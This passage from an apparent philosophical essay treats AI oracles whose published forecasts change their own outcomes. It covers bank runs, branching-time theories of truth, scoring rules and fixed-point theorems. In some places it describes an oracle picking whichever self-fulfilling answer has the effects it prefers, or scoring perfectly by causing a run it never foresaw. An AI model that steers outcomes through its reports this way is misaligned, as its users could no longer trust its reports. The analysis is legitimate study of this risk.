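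For an oracle, the right-hand column matters more, because the report does not exist until the oracle issues it. When an AI thinks "there will be a run" on Monday morning, it is still open whether there will be one, but publishing the same words in the paper settles the question. MacFarlane's rule, under which speakers must withdraw a prediction if someone shows that the event is still open, therefore does not require the paper to withdraw its prediction. If depositors were less predictable, the question would still be open after noon and the theories would diverge again.

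### Three things the oracle might mean

A forecast of a run could mean any of three things. R stands for "the paper prints 'run'", Fq for "there will be a run", and □ for "it is now settled that".

- "There will be a run" (Fq) concerns only the outcome.
- "If I say so, there will be a run" (□(R → Fq)) is true on Monday morning if a run follows on every history on which the paper prints "run". This treats "if" as Ju and Grilletti do, as narrowing the range of futures.
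- "There would be a run whatever I said" (□Fq) is true on Monday morning if a run follows on every history, whichever report the paper prints.

If depositors will withdraw their money whatever they read, the plain forecast, the conditional and the "whatever I said" claim are all true. If they will do whatever the paper predicts, the conditional is true, the "whatever I said" claim is false, and the plain forecast is open until noon. A paper that correctly predicts a run may therefore have described a bank that was going to fail anyway, or it may have caused a sound bank to fail.

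"Whatever I said" has the same truth condition as the Peircean "will". That condition seemed too strong for everyday predictions, but it suits someone who asks whether the bank is doomed regardless of the news. In the 1960s, Donald MacKay went further and argued that a prediction is true only if revealing it would make no difference. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find this implausible because it makes the truth about an event depend on whether the event is independent of its own causes. They are right about truth, but MacKay's condition still usefully describes one thing an oracle might be reporting.

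If the oracle is a deterministic program, it can make only one report on Monday morning. With these depositors, every history then has the same outcome, so "there will be a run whatever I said" becomes equivalent to "there will be a run". To distinguish the two claims, we have to ask what would have followed a report that the oracle was never going to make, which is why Heitzig treats the report as an intervention. Comparing branches also requires matching up their times, which we can do by calendar for a bank run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) points out that a remark like "if I were in London now" needs a "now" on a branch that did not happen, and that not every tree supplies one.

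An editor deciding what to print needs to know whether there would be a run if she predicted one, and whether there would be a run if she predicted none. The first answer alone doesn't distinguish contrary depositors from those who will stay put, since neither group would run if she predicted a run. But predicting no run is harmless with depositors who will stay put and ruinous with contrary ones, who would then run. A central banker deciding whether to lend needs to know instead what would happen with and without a loan.

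The plain forecast can be perfectly accurate and still mislead someone who has to act. *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, a post about decision theory, discusses a betting problem from Joe Carlsmith. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees pays 1 if they win and −2 if they lose, while a bet on the Red Sox pays 2 or −1. Before you bet, an oracle tells you whether you will win your bet. If you treat its answer as fixed, the Red Sox look better either way, because 2 beats 1 and −1 beats −2. So you always back the Red Sox and lose 0.7 per game on average, even though the oracle is always right. If you ignored the oracle and backed the Yankees, you would gain 0.7 per game on average.

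The oracle's statement "you will win" covers only the bet you actually make. It doesn't mean that you would win whichever bet you placed. To choose well, you need to know what would result from each bet. *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a version of causal decision theory that formalises this by assigning to each act the probabilities of the worlds that would result from it.

Developers may not know which kind of prediction their oracle has learned to make. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* observes that if no prediction in the training data affected its own outcome, the data fit both an oracle that predicts what will happen and one that predicts what would happen if it made no prediction. The two give the same answers until people begin to act on the predictions in ways that affect the outcomes.

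### A device that does the opposite

Sensible people can produce the same pattern as contrary depositors. Suppose the central bank lends to the troubled bank only if the newspaper forecasts a run. Either forecast will then be wrong. If the paper prints "run", the loan arrives and there is no run. If it prints "no run", no loan arrives, the cash runs low and people start to queue.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box needs no free will, and a very short computer program could control it.

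Rummens and Cuypers reduce the problem to an equation. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The predictor must make P = A. Once the device reads the prediction, A = not-P, so the predictor has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. More generally, if A = f(P), the predictor has to solve P = f(P), which means finding a fixed point of f.

They think that such equations will generally have no solution, and call the obedient case exceptional. Simple counting does not support this. Of all the deterministic ways to react to n possible answers, the fraction that leaves no answer that would come true is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is a quarter when there are two answers, as in the table above, and approaches about 37 per cent as n grows. But real reactions are not a random sample, and people often have reasons to defeat a prediction.

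In the contrary case, once the paper prints "run", no remaining history contains a run, so the statement is false on all six theories of truth. Allowing probabilities changes this, as a later section explains.

There is still a truth about what will happen. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a predictor that prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. The device then outputs 1. Everyone can work this out in advance, and the predictor can compute it too, but giving the device that answer would make it false. The predictor could still put a correct forecast in a sealed envelope. The newspaper could also print both conditionals: "If we forecast a run there will be none, and if we forecast none there will be one." This stays true even if readers react to it, because it makes no claim about what they will do after reading it.

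*Truth and Falsity in Buridan's Bridge* (Égré, 2022) discusses Buridan's version of a medieval puzzle with the same structure. Plato guards a bridge and swears to let Socrates cross if the first thing Socrates says is true, and to throw him in the water if it is false. Socrates replies, "You will throw me in the water." If Plato throws him in, Socrates spoke truly, so Plato should have let him cross. If Plato lets him cross, Socrates spoke falsely, so Plato should have thrown him in.

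Thomas Bradwardine, who treated the puzzle before Buridan, held that the traveller's statement is false. In *Don Quixote*, where the penalty is hanging, Sancho Panza finds the arguments on each side equal and recommends mercy. Buridan held that the statement is an ordinary future contingent, which Plato can make true or false, and that the oath must be given up. Buridan's answer seems the best model for the red and green box. There is nothing wrong with the sentence "it will flash green", and the contradiction comes from also promising that the prediction will be right and that the box will defy it. Unlike Plato, who can break his oath, a working box cannot depart from its program, so the prediction has to be wrong.

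### Why determinism does not guarantee an oracle

In a deterministic world, the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. But even a system with that information and enough computing power could not correctly announce which light the box will flash, because the box's response would make the announcement false.

Ismael uses "natural oracle" for a physical system that can predict everything in its future from what it knows of the past, and argues that determinism does not make one possible. Part of the argument concerns what such a system can know. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events determines a future event only when combined with the fact that nothing else exists, because something missing from the list might exert a force. Local observation cannot establish that fact. In special relativity, something that will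 affect the box by Tuesday may still be too far away on Monday for any signal from it to have reached the oracle.

Even if the oracle knew all of this, its prediction would still be one of the causes of the event. It would therefore have to predict its own prediction, and each new conclusion would change the input to the calculation. Faster computing does not help, because the box always acts after the prediction. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, calls this interference and distinguishes it from two more familiar problems. One is ignorance, as when a wall blocks your view of something that is there. The other is disturbance, as when you open the fridge to see whether the light is on and so change what you wanted to observe. With interference, as when an election forecast affects how people vote, there is no result independent of the forecast.

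In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst argues that limits on what the system can know do not explain why it fails. Suppose that a system gathers a great deal of information and then guesses that it has everything. The guess could be right, and if the system then calculates correctly, its prediction should be right too, but the box will still falsify it. Dorst defends a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later gave up. On this view, laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens, including the failed prediction, so nobody could have used the true laws to make that prediction. The solution also requires that facts about the future do not exist yet.

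Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think no such solution is necessary. Their example combines the sentence "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow" with the claim that you will choose not to after hearing it. Together, these claims are incoherent whether or not determinism is true, and they give no reason to think natural oracles are impossible.

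The lucky guess does not affect Ismael's point about interference. The total state that the system correctly guesses includes the system itself, so it already fixes what the system will announce. As Rummens and Cuypers put it, the initial state determines both P and A, so requiring that P = A adds a third equation with only two unknowns. When the box works, P and A differ. Something must then go wrong between the correct guess and the announcement, and Dorst is right that we can't tell from this what it is. But that question is about laws of nature, while whether a newspaper can print a true yes-or-no forecast depends only on how its readers would react to each one.

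### The soothsayer in Central Park

Sayan and Çağatay (2019), in *Logical and Nomological Obstacles to Foreknowledge of the Future*, draw the stronger conclusion that no machine could infallibly answer people's questions about the future. They imagine such a machine in Central Park. If it told someone that she would die in a train accident, she would stop taking trains and make the answer false, so it can never give that answer to anyone who could act on it. People who ask it how they will die therefore never die of avoidable causes, and they live longer than other people. But the machine can only see the future and report it, and Sayan and Çağatay find no causal process by which this could lengthen lives.

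Someone who avoids trains after hearing "train accident" acts like Ismael's box for that one answer. The two arguments match up to this point, but the step from there to longer lives is weak. In a note, Sayan and Çağatay let the machine give no answer, perhaps by blowing a fuse, when someone plans to eat the pear if it predicts the apple and vice versa. Suppose it can also give no answer to questions about death, and consider a woman who would otherwise die on a train next year. "A train accident" would be false once she heard it. "Heart failure at ninety" would also be false, unless hearing it kept her off the train. If no answer would come true, the machine stays silent, and she gains no extra years unless the silence frightens her into being careful.

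Some answer might change her habits and then come true. She would then live longer for the ordinary reason that she acted on what she read. Sayan and Çağatay accept elsewhere in the paper that the machine's predictions help cause people's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the machine lacks the power to change lives.

They consider a machine that withholds bad news, but object that it would have to know what people regard as bad and hide good news from anyone who might want to spoil it. This objection is reasonable if the machine can only see the future. But an AI that could predict its readers' reactions would only need to check whether each answer would still be true after everyone had read it, so it would not need to know what they welcome.

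Their argument therefore rules out an oracle that answers every question in public and is never wrong, but not one that sometimes declines to answer. They also allow for vague soothsayers, since a prediction like "You will have a serious accident in the next five years" gives the listener little idea what to avoid.

### Predictions that are their own explanation

Obedient depositors pose a problem because they would make either forecast true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Rennick, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of case in which a prediction helps bring about what it describes. In one story, a fortune-teller tells a man that he will be wearing red shoes when he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day. The fortune-teller has no access to the future, and causation runs only from the prediction to the shoes.

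The other kind is a causal loop. Billy is on a game show where he can take one box or two, and he has always insisted that he will take two. A predictor who can see the future sees him take one box and tells him so, and he takes one box because she told him. Each event has a cause, but nothing outside the loop explains why the prediction and the choice are both one box rather than two.

Rennick argues that loops like this are odd but not impossible. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that they have no explanation as a whole, and compared them to other things people already accept as inexplicable, such as the decay of a tritium atom. Richard Hanley thinks it is a mistake to ask where the information originally came from, because a loop has no beginning. Rennick adds that prophecy loops require less coincidence than many time-travel stories, because no object has to return to its original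 condition and people often go along with a prediction willingly.

Billy takes one box, as predicted, and this involves no contradiction. With an obedient device, every answer is correct because it only has to satisfy P = P. A contrary device would make a correct answer impossible, since the answer would have to satisfy P = not-P.

An ordinary AI oracle cannot see the future, so its self-fulfilling reports resemble the fortune-teller's and involve no causal loop. When "run" and "no run" would both have been true, the newspaper prints "run" because of something in the oracle's program, perhaps the order in which it checks the answers, and not because of any fact about the bank. Ismael imagines asking an oracle what answer is about to appear on its own output channel. Any answer it gives will be correct, so it can pick the one with the effects it prefers. When depositors are obedient, the newspaper's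 AI can likewise pick either of two true answers, but one of them causes a bank run.

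## Degrees of belief and the moment of scoring

The newspaper's AI normally prints a probability rather than a plain "there will be a run". Suppose that on Monday it reports a 70 per cent chance of a run on Tuesday and, for now, that nobody who could affect the bank reads the report. Nothing on Monday settles whether the run will happen, so it is hard to see what the 70 per cent figure could be right or wrong about.

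Part of this difficulty arises even for settled facts, because a degree of belief between 0 and 1 is never true or false. *Guesswork* (Horowitz 2026) makes this point and proposes to judge degrees of belief by the guesses they license. Someone who has to pick one of two statements, and wants only to pick a true one, should pick the one they are more confident of. Confidence of 0.7 in a run licenses the guess "run" over "no run", and so does confidence of 0.6. But suppose the alternative to "run" is that a ball just drawn from an urn is red, when 65 per cent of the balls in the urn are red. Then confidence of 0.7 licenses "run", while confidence of 0.6 licenses "red". A degree of belief gains accuracy from each true guess it licenses and loses accuracy from each false one, where a guess counts only if one option is true and the other false.

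That last condition matters if the future is open. Supervaluationists like Thomason hold that "run" and "no run" both lack a truth value on Monday, while Peirceans hold that both are false. On either view, neither is true yet, so a forecast of 70 per cent is not yet accurate or inaccurate.

Yet people seem to hold degrees of belief about the future just as they do about the past. In *The Modal Future*, Cariani compares a fair coin that is about to be flipped with one that President Kennedy flipped in 1961 without noting how it landed. Confidence of about 50 per cent in heads seems right for both. Anyone who thinks the future is open has to allow for equal confidence in the two cases or explain why they differ.

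### How confident can one be in something that isn't true yet?

Williams argues that truth-value gaps leave no room for it. The argument starts from the idea that belief aims at truth, and measures the inaccuracy of a degree of belief b(p) as

|t(p) − b(p)|,

where t(p) is 1 if p is true and 0 otherwise. If "there will be a run" is neither true nor false on Monday, t is 0 for it, and t is also 0 for "there will be no run". The forecaster who gives them 0.7 and 0.3 is off by 0.7 on one and 0.3 on the other. Someone who gives both of them 0 is perfectly accurate.

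One could object that t lumps gaps together with falsehoods. Williams has a second argument that doesn't use t. On the gap view, it is inconsistent to say "there will be a run, and it is not true that there will be a run", because if the whole sentence were true, its first half would be true and its second half would deny that. The argument also needs a principle linking logic to confidence. Call 1 minus one's confidence in a statement its improbability. The conclusion of a valid argument should never have a higher improbability than its premises have in total. Now take the two halves of the inconsistent sentence as premises and the whole sentence as the conclusion:

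- The conclusion is inconsistent, so its improbability is 1.
- A forecaster who is certain of the gap gives the second premise an improbability of 0.
- The first premise must therefore have an improbability of 1, which means that the forecaster should have no confidence at all that there will be a run.

The same reasoning applies to "there will be no run". But "either there will be a run or there will be no run" is true on every history, so the forecaster should be certain of it. Ordinary probability theory rules out giving 1 to an "or" statement and 0 to both of its parts. The theory of Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which generalises probability theory, allows this, so the position isn't incoherent.

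But it makes forecasts useless for decisions. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, and another pays £1 if it lands tails at least once. The first is worth about a tenth of a penny and the second almost the full pound. Someone with no confidence in either outcome would value both tickets at nothing and have no reason to prefer the second. The position also conflicts with the principle that someone who knows the chance of an event should have a degree of confidence in it equal to that chance.

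Williams considers one way to avoid this problem. Perhaps people don't strictly believe anything about open events but hold opinions within a fiction that there is only one future, much as readers hold that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. The difficulty is in settling what is true in that fiction. On David Lewis's account, the coin lands heads in the fiction if it would land heads were the story told as known fact. But the story is equally compatible with tails, so that claim is false, and confidence drops to 0 again. On Robert Stalnaker's account of such conditionals, the claim is indeterminate, so the confidence of someone who believes in truth-value gaps also drops to 0. Williams concludes that the future may be open but that its openness should not be understood as a truth-value gap.

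MacFarlane thinks gaps are less damaging than this. In *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, he distinguishes saying that a statement is not true as made on Monday from accepting its negation. Someone who believes in gaps says that "there will be a run" is not true as made on Monday, but does not accept "it is not the case that there will be a run". So they never have to say the absurd-sounding "it is not the case that there will be a run, but there probably will be".

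Todd is not persuaded, and *Précis of The Open Future* compares the gap theorist to someone who holds that "the King of France is bald" is neither true nor false, because there is no such king, but is fairly confident that he is bald. It makes no difference that this person also declines to say that the king isn't bald. The comparison leaves out that whether there was a run will be settled on Tuesday, while whether the king is bald will never be settled. Todd grants elsewhere in the same replies that the future differs from other cases in this respect, but says this means only that there will be something to wonder about tomorrow. But a bank can't wait until then, because it has to decide today how much cash to hold.

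### Zero confidence and Prior's bet

The problem is sharper for Todd's own view, on which every statement that an open event will happen is false. In *The Open Future* (2021), Todd accepts that one's confidence in such a statement should therefore be 0, and this applies to both "there will be a run" and "there will be no run". The ordinary rules of probability still hold, because "either there will be a run or there will be no run" is also false on this view and gets 0, while "it is not the case that there will be a run" gets 1.

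Arthur Prior's Peircean system has the same consequence, and he saw that it makes betting puzzling. *Critical Notice*, Torre's review of Todd's book, retells Prior's objection as a story. Arthur says that it will rain tomorrow and bets on it with Bea. It rains heavily, but when he comes to collect, Bea asks whether he had thought a dry day was impossible. He says of course not. Bea replies that his prediction was therefore false and refuses to pay.

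Todd answers that placing a bet creates an obligation, as making a promise does, and that people don't bet on whether a statement is true. Arthur's bet on rain obliges Bea to pay him the winnings if and only if it rains. It rained, so she has to pay, whether or not his statement was true the day before. This account of bets seems right, and it doesn't depend on Todd's view of the future.

However, it doesn't explain which bets are worth making. On the standard account, a ticket that costs £10 and pays £25 if it rains is a good buy for anyone whose confidence in rain is above 10/25, or 0.4. If everyone's confidence should be 0, nobody should buy one. Todd replies that the value of the bet depends on how strongly the world is currently tending towards rain. The probability of rain tomorrow can then be high even though the probability of the statement "it will rain tomorrow" is 0.

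Torre objects that this forces Todd to say that rain is very likely while denying that it will rain. It is also unclear what someone who is 60 per cent confident of rain is confident in. It can't be the statement that it will rain, which gets 0. Nor can it be a statement about tendencies, because someone could be 95 per cent confident that the world has a 60 per cent tendency towards rain. MacFarlane similarly argues that tendencies are too objective to be what such confidence is about, since a determinist who thinks the result of a coin toss is already fixed can still be 50 per cent confident of heads.

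In the bank example, suppose the oracle doesn't know whether a large depositor has already decided to leave. The chance of a run is 0.9 if the depositor has and 0.5 if not. The oracle thinks these equally likely, so it reports 0.7. That is exactly the degree of belief its evidence supports, but the oracle knows it is wrong as a description of the world's present tendency, which is either 0.9 or 0.5.

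MacFarlane also doubts that "will probably" can be an idiom with its own meaning, as Todd's answer requires. People can know the words "kick" and "bucket" without understanding "kick the bucket", but it would be strange to understand "will" and "probably" without understanding "it will probably rain". People also easily understand "it's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow", where a single "likely" applies to both the past and the future.

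Todd concedes much of this. In *Précis of The Open Future*, Todd calls the problem of confidence "terrible", admits to having no solution, and accepts that tendencies provide at best the objective part of a solution. Todd's main defence is that others have the same problem. Lewis held that if Curley, who has free will, was never offered a bribe, it is false that he would have taken it and also false that he would have refused. Yet Lewis would presumably allow that Curley would probably have taken it. Todd says that if this makes sense, it also makes sense to call a run probable even though the prediction that it will happen is false. Torre thinks that the cases differ. Lewis can say that if a coin had been flipped, the probability of heads would have been a half. That is a different claim from "it would have landed heads", and it gives the probability something to apply to. Todd has not said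 what the probability applies to when the claim is about the future.

### Knowing what is still open

Another option, which comes from work by Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron, is to keep the future open while holding that every forecast is true or false. Cariani explores it in *Human Foreknowledge*. On this view, nothing settles which of several possible futures is the actual one, but it is settled that "there will be a run" is either true or false. Cariani compares this to standing on the border between Washington DC and Maryland. You are definitely in one or the other, but not definitely in DC and not definitely in Maryland.

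The aim is to show that people can know things about an open future, such as that a crystal glass dropped from the tenth floor will shatter. The obvious objection is that nobody can know something that is still indeterminate. Cariani identifies three assumptions, any one of which would support it:

- If something is true, it is determinately true.
- If it is still possible that something won't happen, then nobody is in a position to rule that out.
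- If someone knows something, it is determinate that they know it.

The last of these is the most tempting, and Nuel Belnap and his co-authors accepted it. The sceptic argues from it that if I determinately know that the glass will shatter, then it will determinately shatter, since only truths can be known, and so its shattering was never open. Cariani rejects all three assumptions and says that when it is indeterminate whether the glass will shatter, it can also be indeterminate whether I know that it will.

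Whether an oracle knew something on Monday can then depend on what happens on Tuesday. This is odd, but no odder than Ockham's idea that the truth of Monday's forecast depends on Tuesday, and most of it follows from that idea if knowledge requires truth.

The bigger gain for a 70 per cent forecast is that Williams's first argument no longer works. If "there will be a run" is either true or false on Monday, then t(p) is either 1 or 0, though it is unsettled which, and a confidence of 0.7 can be an estimate of that value. The drawback is the notion of indeterminacy. All sides agree that several futures are possible, but MacFarlane doubts that anyone has explained what more it means to say that one of them is actual and that it is indeterminate which.

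### Probability as a truth value

A footnote in Williams's paper mentions a different way to keep the future open without gaps, which is to let truth come in degrees and have confidence match the degree. Sudbery (2015) develops a version of this in *The logic of the future in quantum theory*. On his reading of quantum mechanics, physics does not single out one future experience as the one a person will have. A statement that they will have a particular experience is therefore not simply true, but it is nearly true if the experience is very likely. Sudbery proposes that the truth value of a statement about the future is the probability of what it describes, so it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a statement about the present has a value of either 0 or 1.

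He wants an account that works for someone who never acts on probabilities. His example is himself in retirement, reading newspapers in the garden. He runs no experiments and places no bets, but still wants to know what is likely to happen. He proposes that a report of a 70 per cent chance of a run is right if "there will be a run" is true to degree 0.7 at that moment.

Łukasiewicz, whose third truth value appeared earlier, later preferred a system in which truth values could be any number from 0 to 1. In both systems, the value of "not q" is 1 minus the value of q. They differ over "and" and "or". For Łukasiewicz, an "or" statement still takes the higher of its parts' values, and an "and" statement takes the lower. For Sudbery, writing τ for the truth value,

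τ(p or q) = τ(p) + τ(q) − τ(p and q),

and the value of "p and q" can lie anywhere from 0 up to the lower of the two, depending on how p and q are related.

Let q be "there will be a run", with a value of 0.5. Then "not q" also has a value of 0.5. Łukasiewicz gives "q or not q" the higher of these two values, which is 0.5. In Sudbery's system, q and "not q" cannot both happen, so "q and not q" has a value of 0, and "q or not q" has a value of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. The table adds other combinations, including one with a rating agency downgrade that is independent of the run and also has a chance of 0.5.

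| Statement | Łukasiewicz | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Run or run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Run or downgrade | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Run or no run | 0.5 | 1 |
| Run and no run | 0.5 | 0 |

Each of the four statements joins two parts with a value of 0.5. If probability were truth-functional, the three "or" statements would have to have the same value, but their probabilities are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The probability of an "or" statement depends on how much its parts overlap, and the separate probabilities don't contain that information. Łukasiewicz's values ignore the overlap, which is why his system can't tell a certainty from a coin toss. (Sudbery writes that Łukasiewicz's values break the addition rule above. In fact they obey it, because the higher and lower of two numbers always add up to the same total as the numbers themselves. The disagreement is really about "and".)

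Many logicians have thought that this disqualifies probabilities as truth values. They use truth tables to define "and" and "or" and to identify logical truths, and probabilities can do neither. The usual practice is to identify the logical truths by ordinary means and then require them to have a probability of 1. Sudbery acknowledges both problems and a further one, that an "or" statement can be fully true when neither of its parts is. His defence borrows from Prior, who read Aristotle's "either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't" as meaning that tomorrow it will be true that there either is or isn't a battle. Todd uses the same distinction for the opposite purpose. On the all-false view, "either there will be a battle or there will be no battle" is false, and Todd thinks that people accept it because they confuse it with "it will be the case that there either is or isn't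 a battle", which is true. Sudbery assumes in his logic that the two are equivalent, so it can't be used to argue against separating them.

Sudbery's proposal is attractive for an oracle because it gives a forecast something to match on the day it is made. But it does so only for chances, so the report of 0.7 that averaged over two possible chances, 0.9 and 0.5, would match neither possible truth value. Nor could anyone check a match directly, because whether there is a run on Tuesday doesn't reveal whether the statement was true to degree 0.7 or 0.6 the day before.

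### Waiting until Tuesday

A scoring rule avoids much of this because it needs only the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.7 scores 0.82 if there is a run and 0.02 if there isn't.

Trying to work out the score on Monday shows how much the theories disagree. The rule can be rewritten so that it takes truth values directly. If the oracle gives 0.7 to "run" and 0.3 to "no run", and these have truth values t₁ and t₂, the score is

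1 − (t₁ − 0.7)² − (t₂ − 0.3)².

With t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0 this gives 0.82, and the other way round it gives 0.02, as before.

| Status of "run" and "no run" on Monday | Score on Monday | Score after a run | Score after no run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | Undefined | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Both false | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| One true, indeterminate which | 0.82 or 0.02, indeterminate which | 0.82 | 0.02 |
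| True to degrees 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

If there are gaps, t₁ and t₂ have no values on Monday, so the score has none either. One could follow Williams and count a gap as 0, but the score would then be 0.42, the same as on the all-false view. An oracle that gave 0 to both outcomes would score a perfect 1, so this rule would be bad for training forecasters.

By Tuesday evening, all the rows agree. MacFarlane's theory describes this practice of judging Monday's statement from a time when the outcome is known. But the score depends on the present-tense fact that there is or isn't a run, which Todd also accepts. It doesn't require MacFarlane's theory, or even that Monday's statement was ever true. Todd's view makes it awkward to mark plain forecasts as true or false, but it causes no trouble for scoring probabilities, for the same reason that Bea has to pay Arthur.

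A single score is weak evidence of whether 0.7 was a good report, since 0.9 would have scored 0.98 after the same run. An average over many forecasts is more informative. If runs follow 70 out of 100 such reports, reporting 0.7 each time scores 0.58 on average, compared with 0.56 for 0.6 and 0.50 for 0.9.

Part of the dispute remains, because the oracle has to choose its report on Monday. To find the report with the highest expected score, it must weight each report's two possible scores by its confidence in a run and in no run. If both weights are 0, as Williams says they must be under gaps and Todd says they should be, every report has an expected score of 0, so the oracle can't use expected score to choose between them. Todd could use tendencies as the weights instead, and a tendency of 0.7 would then make 0.7 the best report. So waiting for the outcome settles how to grade a forecast,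 but an oracle that wants a good score still needs weights that behave like ordinary probabilities when it chooses its report.

### When the report helped to settle the outcome

So far nobody has acted on the forecast. Cariani notes that people can rig a coin they are about to flip, but not Kennedy's. An oracle whose readers respond to its reports is in a similar position, whether or not it means to influence them.

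The obedient depositors run if the paper forecasts a run and stay put if it forecasts none. Suppose the oracle tosses a coin each Monday and prints "100 per cent" if it lands heads and "0 per cent" if it lands tails. The depositors do as forecast, so the oracle gets the maximum score of 1 every week. It has no information about the bank's loans or cash, and it doesn't need to know that the depositors are obedient. Before the toss, whether there will be a run is as open as the toss itself, so even a forecaster who knew every fact about the bank could not do better than 50 per cent.

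An astronomer with a perfect record of predicting eclipses must have had good information about the moon's path, or extraordinary luck. The coin-tossing oracle has the same record without either. This is still true under Cariani's account of knowledge, where the oracle may have known about an event that was still open, but only if it was suitably placed to know. An oracle that relies on a coin has no evidence before the coin lands. Once it has chosen what to print, it could predict the run if it knew how its readers would react, but that would be knowledge of what its own report was about to cause.

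Waiting until Tuesday doesn't help here, because it is still true under all of the theories that there was a run and that the forecast scored 1. The score is the same whether the oracle foresaw the run or caused it.

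## Self-consistent predictions and when they exist

Depositors need the oracle's report to be accurate after they have read it, and only a fixed point, where f(p) = p, meets this requirement. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because people can rely on them. If f(p) could be any distance from p, depositors would learn nothing about their actual risk from a report of 0.2.

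But a fixed point might not exist. If depositors did the opposite of the prediction, neither "run" nor "no run" would come true. Economists and philosophers disagreed for decades about whether all public forecasts of social events have this problem.

### The dispute over public forecasts

Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He thought that any forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity, and so change the outcome it was meant to predict (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Karl Popper, who called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", had similar doubts.

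The philosopher R. C. Buck later gave a typical example, quoted in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026). An agricultural economist foresees a glut of wheat and announces that the price will drop sharply. Growers believe this and plant other crops instead, so there is no glut and the price may even rise a little. The forecast would have been right if the economist had kept it secret.

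Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, called a secret forecast private and an announced one public, and asked when a public forecast could still come true. They answered that the economist should announce a different price from the one forecast privately. Suppose that if growers expect a price of 4, they plant so little that the price ends up at 7, and if they expect 7, they plant so much that it ends up at 4. If their planting changes smoothly with the price they expect, announcing some price between 4 and 7 will lead to exactly that price.

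Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections in the same year. A poll can create a bandwagon effect, where voters join the side that is ahead, or an underdog effect, where they rally to the side that is behind. Either effect would make a forecast that ignored it wrong, but a pollster who knew the size of the effect could adjust for it.

So Morgenstern was right that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, but it doesn't follow that every published forecast is wrong.

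### Why a continuous reaction has a fixed point

Both 1954 papers relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. For a single probability, the proof needs only basic calculus. Draw a square with the report p along the bottom and the resulting chance f(p) up the side. Fixed points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the two are equal. Now consider the gap f(p) − p:

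- At p = 0, the gap is f(0), which can't be negative.
- At p = 1, the gap is f(1) − 1, which can't be positive.
- If f is continuous, the gap changes without jumps as p goes from 0 to 1, so it must be zero somewhere.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line. If you draw from the left side of the square to the right side without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, the line must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's theorem extends the result to questions with more than two outcomes, where the report is a list of probabilities.

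The argument shows that there is at least one fixed point, but there could be many. A stronger condition, from a theorem by Stefan Banach, guarantees exactly one. The condition is that any change in the report changes the chance of a run by at most L times as much, where L is a constant below 1, called a Lipschitz constant. If there were two different fixed points, p and q, then f(p) and f(q) would be as far apart as p and q. But they can be at most L times that far apart, so there can't be two.

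Banach's condition also gives a way to find the fixed point, which is to start with any report, work out the chance of a run it would produce, use that chance as the next report, and repeat. Each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L.

The reaction f(p) = 1 − p narrowly fails this condition because its slope is −1, so L is exactly 1. It still has just one fixed point, at 0.5. But if someone starts at 0.3 and keeps updating, their predictions alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 and never reach 0.5.

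### Reactions that jump

Now suppose the bank will certainly fail without a loan, and the central bank lends only if the newspaper puts the chance of a run at 50 per cent or more. Any report below 0.5 then guarantees a run, and any report of 0.5 or more prevents one, so f(p) drops from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5. No report is a fixed point, because the curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

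Only a downward jump in f can rule out a fixed point. If f is 0.1 below the midpoint and 0.9 above it, both 0.1 and 0.9 are fixed points. Heitzig notes that a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees a fixed point whenever f never decreases, even if f is not continuous. An oracle can therefore lack an accurate report only if a slightly higher forecast makes the event suddenly less likely.

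Such reactions are realistic, since many institutions act when a number crosses a threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cutoff. Harel reviews Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem and concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. The central bank's lending rule is one such case for an oracle that has to publish a single number.

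In a general model of markets under uncertainty, Jordan (1980, *On the predictability of economic events*) found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. He was right that an exactly correct forecast may not exist. Suppose there are 101 voters, and a candidate gets 101 − k votes when a pollster predicts k. No whole number k equals 101 − k, so no forecast is exactly right. But a forecast of 50 votes leads to 51, which is close enough for most purposes. More generally, if raising the forecast by one vote never moves the result by more than one vote, some forecast will be within one vote of the result. Barrow's objection matters much more for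 a yes-or-no forecast, which can't be nearly right because there are only two answers.

### What probabilities add to yes and no

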